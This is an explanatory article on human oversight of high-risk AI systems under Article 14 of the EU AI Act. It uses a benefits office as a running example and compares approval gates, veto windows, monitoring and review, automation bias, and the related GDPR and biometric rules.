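# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: approval before a decision takes effect and review afterwards

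## Whom Article 14 binds, from when, and the ways to place a person over an AI system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively while in use. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply at different times, the last in August 2028.

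The Act's requirements for an AI system depend on the risk of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four risk levels. At the highest level, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency obligations, and the remaining systems are largely unregulated by the Act. Article 14 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, along with rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy.

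The Commission justifies these rules on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or when applying for a public benefit. In a benefits office whose AI system produces 1,000 eligibility decisions a day, an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose their rent money and have no way of seeing what went wrong. Someone in the office has to be able to notice such errors, and Article 14 obliges the system's maker to make that possible.

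### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. One is based on product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on regulated products such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example.

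The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk by this route only if its use appears on the list, which is exhaustive. Point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people for jobs. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals. Point 5(a) covers AI that evaluates whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits and services, so it covers the benefits office. The European Commission notes that the uses listed for public authorities include use by private firms on an authority's behalf.

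Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its maker describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission reads these materials together. If a company presents a general-purpose system as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not exclude them when the company's own examples promote them.

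### Why a human decision-maker does not change the category

Many organisations that automate decisions keep a person at the end of the process. Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, this does not take a system out of the high-risk category, even if the system only recommends and a caseworker decides. Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and the caseworker's involvement does not change that purpose. Article 14 also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If that oversight took a system out of the category, a provider could escape the requirement by meeting part of it.

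Human involvement can affect whether a system counts as high-risk, but only through what the European Commission calls a filter, in Article 6(3) of the Act. A provider may exempt a system from the high-risk category, despite its listed use, if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. What people do around the system can help to show that its task is narrow and procedural, or merely preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has already completed. But the Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Systems that profile people cannot be exempted either. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, for instance by predicting who will commit fraud.

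The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* lists classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations as tasks that can pass the filter, as long as the system does not assess the specific case. In the benefits office, software that sorts incoming letters into payslips and tenancy agreements might qualify. A system that proposes a refusal for a named applicant would not, even if a caseworker read the proposal carefully. A provider also cannot split the second system into small modules and claim the exemption for each, because the Commission treats modules whose joint output materially influences an individual decision as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

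These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were also still a draft in early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page announced a consultation until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, listed a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments among the Commission's recent steps, but no final classification guidelines.

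A second set of guidelines, on how to meet the high-risk requirements themselves, would be more useful to someone designing oversight. The Commission promised this guidance in the May draft, and Article 96 of the Act obliges it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14. None seem to have appeared so far. Technical standards are also late. They matter because the Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the harmonised standard for it. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development. For now, an office planning its oversight has to work mainly from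 the wording of Article 14.

### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that creates an AI system, or commissions someone else to create it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the benefits office buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office's own IT department builds the system, the office is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows that the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, even if they are established outside the EU.

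Article 14 applies first to the provider, because it is a rule about design. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer then assigns the overseers, who watch the system and intervene when needed.

A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the benefits office might license a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and later configure it to decide claims. Although the office did not design the chatbot, it would then have to meet the design duties of Article 14.

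Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must cooperate with the new provider, hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Overseers need this information because they have little idea where to look if they don't know where a system tends to fail. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so an office should read the supplier's terms before repurposing a product.

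### When the rules start to apply

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, they did so because delays in standards and in setting up national authorities would have made compliance needlessly expensive.

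Published accounts disagree on when the lawmakers adopted the amendment. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. According to the regulation's own text, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists as the date of signature. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

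| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system (benefits, recruitment, credit) | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk system for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other older high-risk system | Only once its design changes significantly |

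"Older" in the table means that the system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply to its category. For Annex III systems, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. The May draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026, which the amendment has replaced. The first unit of a given type and model determines whether later units count as older. A benefits office that installs a system in 2029 can therefore have until August 2030, provided that the provider lawfully sold the same model before the cut-off and has not significantly changed its design since. An update that significantly changes the design ends this grace period at once, so offices that rely on the later date need to know what their supplier is changing.

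The wording of Article 14 has not changed since 2024. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and labels amended passages, and Article 14 has no such labels. The list of amendments in the amending regulation skips from Article 11 to Article 17. Work that a provider has already done to meet the 2024 text is therefore still useful.

For some regulated products, though, the amendments affect how far Article 14 applies. The Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where EU product law already gives equivalent or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements; corresponding rules will come through the EU's machinery law. Neither change affects Annex III systems such as the one in the benefits office.

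Article 4 of the Act, which already applies and concerns overseers, requires providers and deployers to support the "AI literacy" of the staff who operate their systems, meaning their understanding of AI and its risks. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so organisations must take measures but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Four ways to place a person over a system

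Article 14 allows the form of oversight to vary between high-risk systems. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. An organisation that meets these requirements can place a person at different points in the process. Four basic arrangements cover most of what it is likely to consider, and it can combine them.

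In an approval gate, or inline approval, an output takes effect only after a person has approved it. In the benefits office, each of the day's 1,000 decisions waits in a queue until a caseworker confirms it, so no decision goes out if nobody comes to work. A caseworker who disagrees can override the system, which means replacing its output with their own decision.

With a veto window, the system's decision takes effect after a fixed time unless a person stops it first. The office might hold every decision for 48 hours, then send it to the applicant unless a caseworker has intervened.

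In live monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene at once, but does not approve each output, and nobody reads most of the individual decisions. A supervisor in the benefits office might track the share of refusals through the day. If that share jumps from 20 to 60 per cent within an hour, the supervisor halts the system and finds out why.

In periodic review, a person checks outputs at set intervals after they have taken effect, either all of them or a sample. For example, a caseworker might recheck the files for 100 of the week's 5,000 benefit decisions every Friday. By then the applicants have received their letters, and some have gone without money. The remedy for a wrong decision is reversal, which means undoing an output that has already taken effect. For an applicant who was wrongly refused, that means granting the benefit and paying the arrears.

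All of these arrangements depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, and people who work with automated systems are prone to automation bias. Article 14 describes this as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. In practice it means relying on an output more than its quality warrants, so frequent agreement with a system that is usually right is not in itself a sign of bias. Suppose that 50 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong. A team of caseworkers that approves 950 and rejects 50 may have judged every case correctly, while a team that approves 995 has let through at least 45 wrong decisions. Telling good judgement from automation bias therefore requires knowing how often the system errs, as well as how often the caseworkers agree with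 it.

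## What "effective" oversight requires, clause by clause

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 apply to every high-risk system, and the fifth adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification. Under paragraph 1, as the European Commission reproduces it, providers must design and develop a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Someone must therefore be able to oversee the benefits office's system while it handles real claims, and testing it before release is not enough on its own.

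Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A system that misspells one name in ten may therefore need less oversight than one that wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred, because someone whose claim is refused can lose their home. Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces describes as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, a provider that sells a system to prepare decisions should foresee that busy caseworkers may start to treat the system's proposals as final.

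Paragraph 2 gives particular weight to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is additional to these requirements, so a provider cannot sell an inaccurate system and leave the caseworkers to correct its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns against this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

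Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a legal commentary on the Act, raises a similar concern in a podcast episode summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026). She warns against relaxing other safeguards because a person is involved. According to the summary, people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can give those affected a hearing. In the benefits office, a caseworker might do more good by listening to an applicant whose circumstances do not fit the form than by redoing the system's calculations.

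Paragraph 3 ties oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context, so the office would need stronger measures for a system that sends out refusals by itself than for one that proposes them to a caseworker, and still stronger ones if the claims are for emergency payments. The provider can build some measures into the system, such as a delay before any refusal goes out, and the deployer can carry out others, such as a rule that nobody reviews claims for more than two hours at a stretch. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market or into service.

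The wording lets a provider rely on only one of these types, so a manual of instructions for caseworkers might in principle be enough. That would be hard to defend, though, because the risk-management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

Recital 73 explains Article 14. It is part of the Act's preamble, so it helps courts interpret the rules but creates no duties itself. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). In the benefits office, this could be a cap on refusals per hour, enforced by separate software. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. A stop button alone would not do this, because a supervisor who sees refusals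 rise also needs to know whether a rise of that size is normal at the end of the month.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must enable overseers to have, "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that, because of this qualification, not every system needs every measure in full. It also criticises the list as a "loose collection of items", in which a concrete stop button appears alongside a vague requirement to understand the system's limitations. The Act does not prescribe specific screens or training courses, so the office and its supplier have to work them out from the wording.

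**Understanding and monitoring (a).** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies. Caseworkers need to know which claims the system handles badly, but they do not need to understand its mathematics. Suppose the provider's tests show that the system gets wrong 3 per cent of claims from employees and 15 per cent from self-employed people, whose income varies. The caseworker's screen should mark the self-employed claims. The supervisor's screen should show today's share of refusals next to its usual range. Training should include examples of the system's failures. The EDPS recommends this and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Caseworkers also need the authority to have an odd pattern investigated, even when each decision looks defensible on its own.

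**Staying aware of automation bias (b).** The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, which suggests that one warning in an induction course is not enough. The screen could show the claim first, and the system's proposal only after the caseworker has noted a provisional judgement. This might help because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, a person who has already seen a score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Training should teach caseworkers that they are especially likely to become inattentive when a system is reliable, because they can stop checking for a long time before anything goes wrong. Authority here largely means being allowed enough time, so a caseworker must be able to spend twenty minutes on a difficult file without getting into trouble over a missed target.

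**Interpreting the output (c).** Suppose the system gives a claim a score of 0.62 and proposes a refusal. The caseworker can do little with that score unless the screen also shows that approval requires 0.65 and which income records the system used. Her training has to explain what the score measures, since 0.62 could mean a 62 per cent chance that the applicant qualifies or 62 per cent of the available points. She also needs access to the underlying documents and permission to ask the applicant for a missing payslip. Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input, an omission that Sterz and colleagues criticise. In a benefits office the input will often matter most, because a system that reads a yearly income as a monthly one can refuse a claim wrongly even if it processes that figure correctly.

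**Departing from the output (d).** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overriding the output on screen should take about as little effort as approving it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding if they doubt they can justify it well. The office also needs a way to reopen decisions it has already sent. In training, caseworkers could practise on claims where they should depart from the system's proposal. The office should settle in writing who may sign a decision that contradicts the system and who may reopen a decision after the applicant has received the letter.

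**Intervening and stopping (e).** Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state", with a stop button or a similar procedure. Standing still is usually safe for a robot arm, but a benefits system that stops completely may leave people without money if existing payments run through the same software. A safe state for the office might therefore mean that no new decisions go out, existing payments continue and incoming claims move to a manual queue, with the screen confirming each step. Staff need to rehearse the procedure, and the supervisor on duty needs the authority to start it without first finding a director. The office should also plan how to clear the backlog, which would reach 5,000 decisions after a working week if the system normally makes 1,000 a day.

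### What the provider owes and what the office owes

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain at minimum, including the accuracy the deployer can expect, known circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups of people. An office that cannot find its supplier's error rate for self-employed applicants should therefore ask for it before signing a contract.

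Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes the Act as more prescriptive for providers, and the difference in detail is large. Article 14(4) lists five abilities, while Article 26(2) lets the deployer judge what is "necessary". Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

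This freedom covers the decisions that probably matter most to a caseworker. If ten caseworkers with seven working hours each have to approve the office's 1,000 daily decisions, they have just over four minutes per decision, without breaks, and no interface can change that. The office has to hire more people, send them fewer decisions or accept that they will read some files superficially. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for hiring systems, including who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it takes place. An office can answer both before it decides how many caseworkers it needs.

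Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the duty can apply even when nobody is physically injured. If the benefits office finds that its system has been refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, it must report this as well as correct the individual files.

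### When oversight counts as effective

The Act does not define "effective". Article 14(4) lists abilities but sets no level of performance, so courts will eventually have to decide whether a particular arrangement is effective. Sterz and colleagues propose a definition based on the aim in paragraph 2, which is to reduce risk. Under their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

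One condition is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from its output. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Overseers also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, the available interventions and their likely effects. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the work so uneventful that their mind wanders. Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the required power, knowledge and self-control but use them to move applicants of colour down the ranking.

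Sterz and colleagues regard causal power, knowledge and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, which they caution against equating with legal responsibility. On their account, a caseworker who could not have known that a refusal was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through. Oversight can also have purposes other than reducing risk. They cite Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on human oversight in the Act for the hope that people may be better than AI systems at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision.

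The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the overseer must be able to override the system when appropriate. An exhausted caseworker with full authority would have agency in this sense but too little self-control. The EDPS addresses fatigue separately, in its recommendations on working conditions and time for review, so an office that uses its version of the conditions as a checklist should add those recommendations.

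Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation. The two definitions overlap a good deal, since better decisions usually lead to better outcomes.

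The difference between these definitions and the four conditions is larger. The conditions describe what an overseer is able and willing to do, while the EDPS looks at the results. A well-trained, attentive caseworker may still miss most of the system's errors because they are hard to see. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacked enough knowledge, but her office would discover this only by measuring results. The conditions are therefore more useful for designing oversight, while measuring outcomes is more useful for judging whether it works.

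*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines effective oversight by the harm it reduces, and includes the risks that human intervention itself introduces. These risks can be substantial. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, and caseworkers correct 30 of them but mistakenly overturn 40 of the 950 correct ones. The office then has 60 wrong decisions, ten more than if nobody had intervened, even though its caseworkers caught most of the system's errors.

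An older case from Poland shows how the conditions can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the classification. For each of the four conditions, the table lists the closest provisions, largely following Sterz and colleagues, and the problems the EDPS reports.

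| Condition | Closest provisions in the Act | Polish employment services |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Article 26(2) | Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides |
| Epistemic access | Article 14(4)(a), (b) and (c); "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) | Insufficient training, no clear guidelines on overriding, outputs that were hard to assess |
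| Self-control | Article 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) | Excessive workloads |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities |

The arrangement clearly failed on causal power and knowledge. The evidence on self-control is weaker, because heavy workloads make inattention likely but do not prove it. Nothing in the EDPS's account suggests that the advisers had bad intentions, since their managers were the ones who feared scrutiny. Most of the failures were organisational, so even if a supplier had provided an excellent override button, managers could still have forbidden the advisers to use it.

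The EDPS illustrates the lack of fitting intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human review. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. It may be a little unfair to attribute this to the intentions of staff. Someone who wants to check a notice but has no time has fitting intentions, and Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to knowledge and causal power. But intentions depend partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

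Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that an overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process and intervene in it. Under their definition, a person does not become an overseer by clicking "approve" on every decision. A caseworker at an approval gate is part of the process that produces decisions, which may make it harder to keep a critical distance from it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to both approve decisions and oversee the process. In that case they recommend an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or a system that flags disagreements between the caseworker and independent benchmarks. They do not present their account as an interpretation of the Act's terms. The legislators seem to have been less strict about separating the two roles, since Recital 73 allows the person operating a biometric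 system to be one of the two who verify a match.

### The dispute over automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14(4)(b) appears to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in the legislative history to explain the choice. Other biases can affect overseers, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Because the Act names only over-reliance, a provider might encourage overseers to rely on the system too little, for instance by having it express doubt about its outputs. Caseworkers might then reject more correct decisions, which would harm both the office and the applicants.

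Their main objection is that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Its causes include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment at work and the design of the interface. The provider controls the system's design, the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' obligations, does not mention automation bias.

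Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is the right target. A provider may treat the rule as a duty to notify and do no more than add a warning to the manual. A caseworker with four minutes per claim may know about automation bias and still rely too much on the system. More time might help her, but a rule about awareness does not clearly require it, because it would not make her more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. Experiments are needed to find out how well particular measures work.

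Breaches would be difficult to prove. Awareness is an inner state, and a single wrong approval rarely shows that the caseworker was biased. People may also dispute which decisions were correct, particularly when judging fairness. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider's benchmark requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and misses the benchmark. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU anti-discrimination law does not bind a court to the provider's figure. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

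The best reply to their objection is that other duties in the Act fill much of the gap. Under Article 9, as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Over-reliance is foreseeable, since the Act itself names it. The provider must then reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, train deployers. It must also take account of the experience and training it can expect deployers to have and the context in which they will presumably use the system. A company that sells mainly to overstretched public offices therefore cannot design only for experts with plenty of time. The provider must also test that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, so it arguably has to test whether people can oversee the system.

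Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It does not make the provider responsible for understaffing in a benefits office, but Article 26(2) can cover that problem, because caseworkers who have no time to read the files lack the "necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier themselves consider it plausible that deployers must enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. If courts read the general wording this way, the reply succeeds on the question of who is responsible, but it does little about the difficulty of proof. It also does not help with systems that a provider has exempted from the high-risk category under Article 6(3), because none of these duties apply to them, even if staff rely too heavily on the output.

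Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and hold both providers and deployers responsible. The standard on human oversight is unfinished, but Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guideline with practical measures for implementing Article 14.

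## When the law requires a person to act before a decision takes effect

Article 14 contains no general requirement that a person approve each output of a high-risk AI system. None of its first four paragraphs, as the European Commission reproduces them, requires anyone's consent before an output takes effect. The power to "reverse" an output suggests that some outputs will take effect before anyone has checked them. The benefits office may still choose to have a person approve each of its 1,000 daily decisions first.

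### Is a person who approves decisions an overseer?

In their March 2026 paper, Baum and Laux treat approval and oversight as different roles. They use "gate" for a person who must approve each decision before the process can continue, and "switch" for a person who has a limited time to veto a decision and can only correct a process that runs without them. An influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts the two arrangements on adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind.

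Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a switch. In their view, overseeing a process means supervising it from outside, live or at intervals, and correcting it when necessary. An office where no one approves decisions, but a trained supervisor watches the system and can stop it, may therefore protect applicants better than one where caseworkers click "approve" on every letter without judging the case.

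They are clearly right that a click does not prove oversight. Their claim that oversight must come from outside the process is weaker, because it follows largely from how they define the word. Article 14, which is headed "Human oversight", includes what they would call a gate. Its fifth paragraph forbids deployers to act on certain biometric matches until two people have confirmed them. Their account of oversight is not offered as an interpretation of the Act's terms, so it is no reason to think that an approval gate cannot count as oversight under Article 14. The office still has to show that the people who give approval can do the job.

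Often the same person has to fill both roles. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver in an autonomous car, who must choose the destination before the car can set off and must also be ready to take over if it drives badly. The two roles can conflict in the benefits office, where a caseworker who approves decisions has to keep the queue moving but as an overseer sometimes has to hold it up. After months of working with the system, she may also have adopted its criteria for a suspicious claim. Baum and Laux suggest an independent overseer who looks for patterns, and a further layer that checks compliance with legal and internal rules. They concede that this reduces the tension without removing it. In a small office, the independent overseer could be a colleague who doesn't approve decisions but compares refusals across types of applicant every week.

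### The case for prior approval

One can also argue that effective oversight of some high-risk uses requires a person to approve outputs before they take effect. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, and some harm cannot be repaired by the time a reviewer finds it. Suppose the benefits system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit. If a reviewer discovers the error two months later, the office can pay the arrears, but the family may have lost its home. Live monitoring would probably not help either, because one wrong decision hardly changes the day's statistics. If oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the office arguably needs someone to check such a case before the payment stops.

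Little published work supports reading Article 14 as a duty to approve decisions before they take effect. The closest source is a comment by Royce Priem on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, where people write as individuals. Priem argues that points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) assume an opportunity to intervene, and that organisations need evidence that it existed when the person acted. This argument supports requiring a real opportunity to intervene, which is weaker than a duty to approve.

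The wording of the fifth paragraph does not settle whether the first four already require prior approval. If they did, lawmakers would seem to have had no reason to demand confirmation again for biometric systems. But the fifth paragraph applies "in addition" to the others, so its purpose may have been to add a second person. Even if oversight sometimes has to prevent harm, a veto window can do that too if someone reads the case in time. The argument for requiring prior approval is therefore strongest where the office cannot guarantee a timely reading and the harm would be hard to undo. A court could find that only prior approval is effective in such a case, but the finding would apply to that particular use, not to all high-risk systems.

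### Rules that set the moment

Some EU rules specify when a person must act. They appear in the AI Act; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data; the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, which governs the screening of air passengers' booking data; and the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who work through apps such as Uber.

| When | Rule | What it requires |
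|---|---|---|
| Before | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it |
| Before | AI Act, Article 5(3) | A court or independent authority authorises police use of live biometric identification in public |
| Before | GDPR, Article 22(1) | A person takes a meaningful part in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies |
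| Before | Passenger Name Record Directive and judgment C-817/19 | An official reviews each automated match before the authorities act on it |
| Before | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A person takes any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account |
| Within a deadline | AI Act, Article 5(3), urgent cases | Police request authorisation within 24 hours |
| Within a deadline | AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police who search recorded material for a suspect request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours |
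| Within a deadline | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform answers a worker's request for review within two weeks |
| After | GDPR, Article 22(3) | A person reviews a permitted automated decision if the individual asks |
| After | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(1) | The platform evaluates the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years |

### Biometric identification

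Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. It does not include checking that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a stadium's system could flag faces without this check, but staff could not turn anyone away because of a match until two people had confirmed it.

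The word "separately" matters because two verifiers whose errors are independent will rarely both confirm the same false match. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both will confirm only one in a hundred. This benefit shrinks if the second person can see what the first decided, or if both mistake the same close resemblance for a match.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself, but lawmakers can remove the second check in these areas, where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

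Under Articles 5(3) and 26(10), by contrast, a court or authority authorises the use of a system and does not check its individual matches. Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A judicial or independent administrative authority must find in advance that each permitted use is necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

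Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded material, such as comparing a suspect's photograph with last week's station footage. Investigators need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review, and must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect and rely on objective, verifiable facts with a direct link to the offence. Under both Article 5 and Article 26(10), nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output, so an officer with a valid authorisation still needs more than the match to make an arrest. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, while Article 26(10) follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems.

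### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that this right works as a general prohibition, so a person must normally review the case before the final decision. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the individual's explicit consent. In these cases, human involvement comes after the decision, when the individual can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene.

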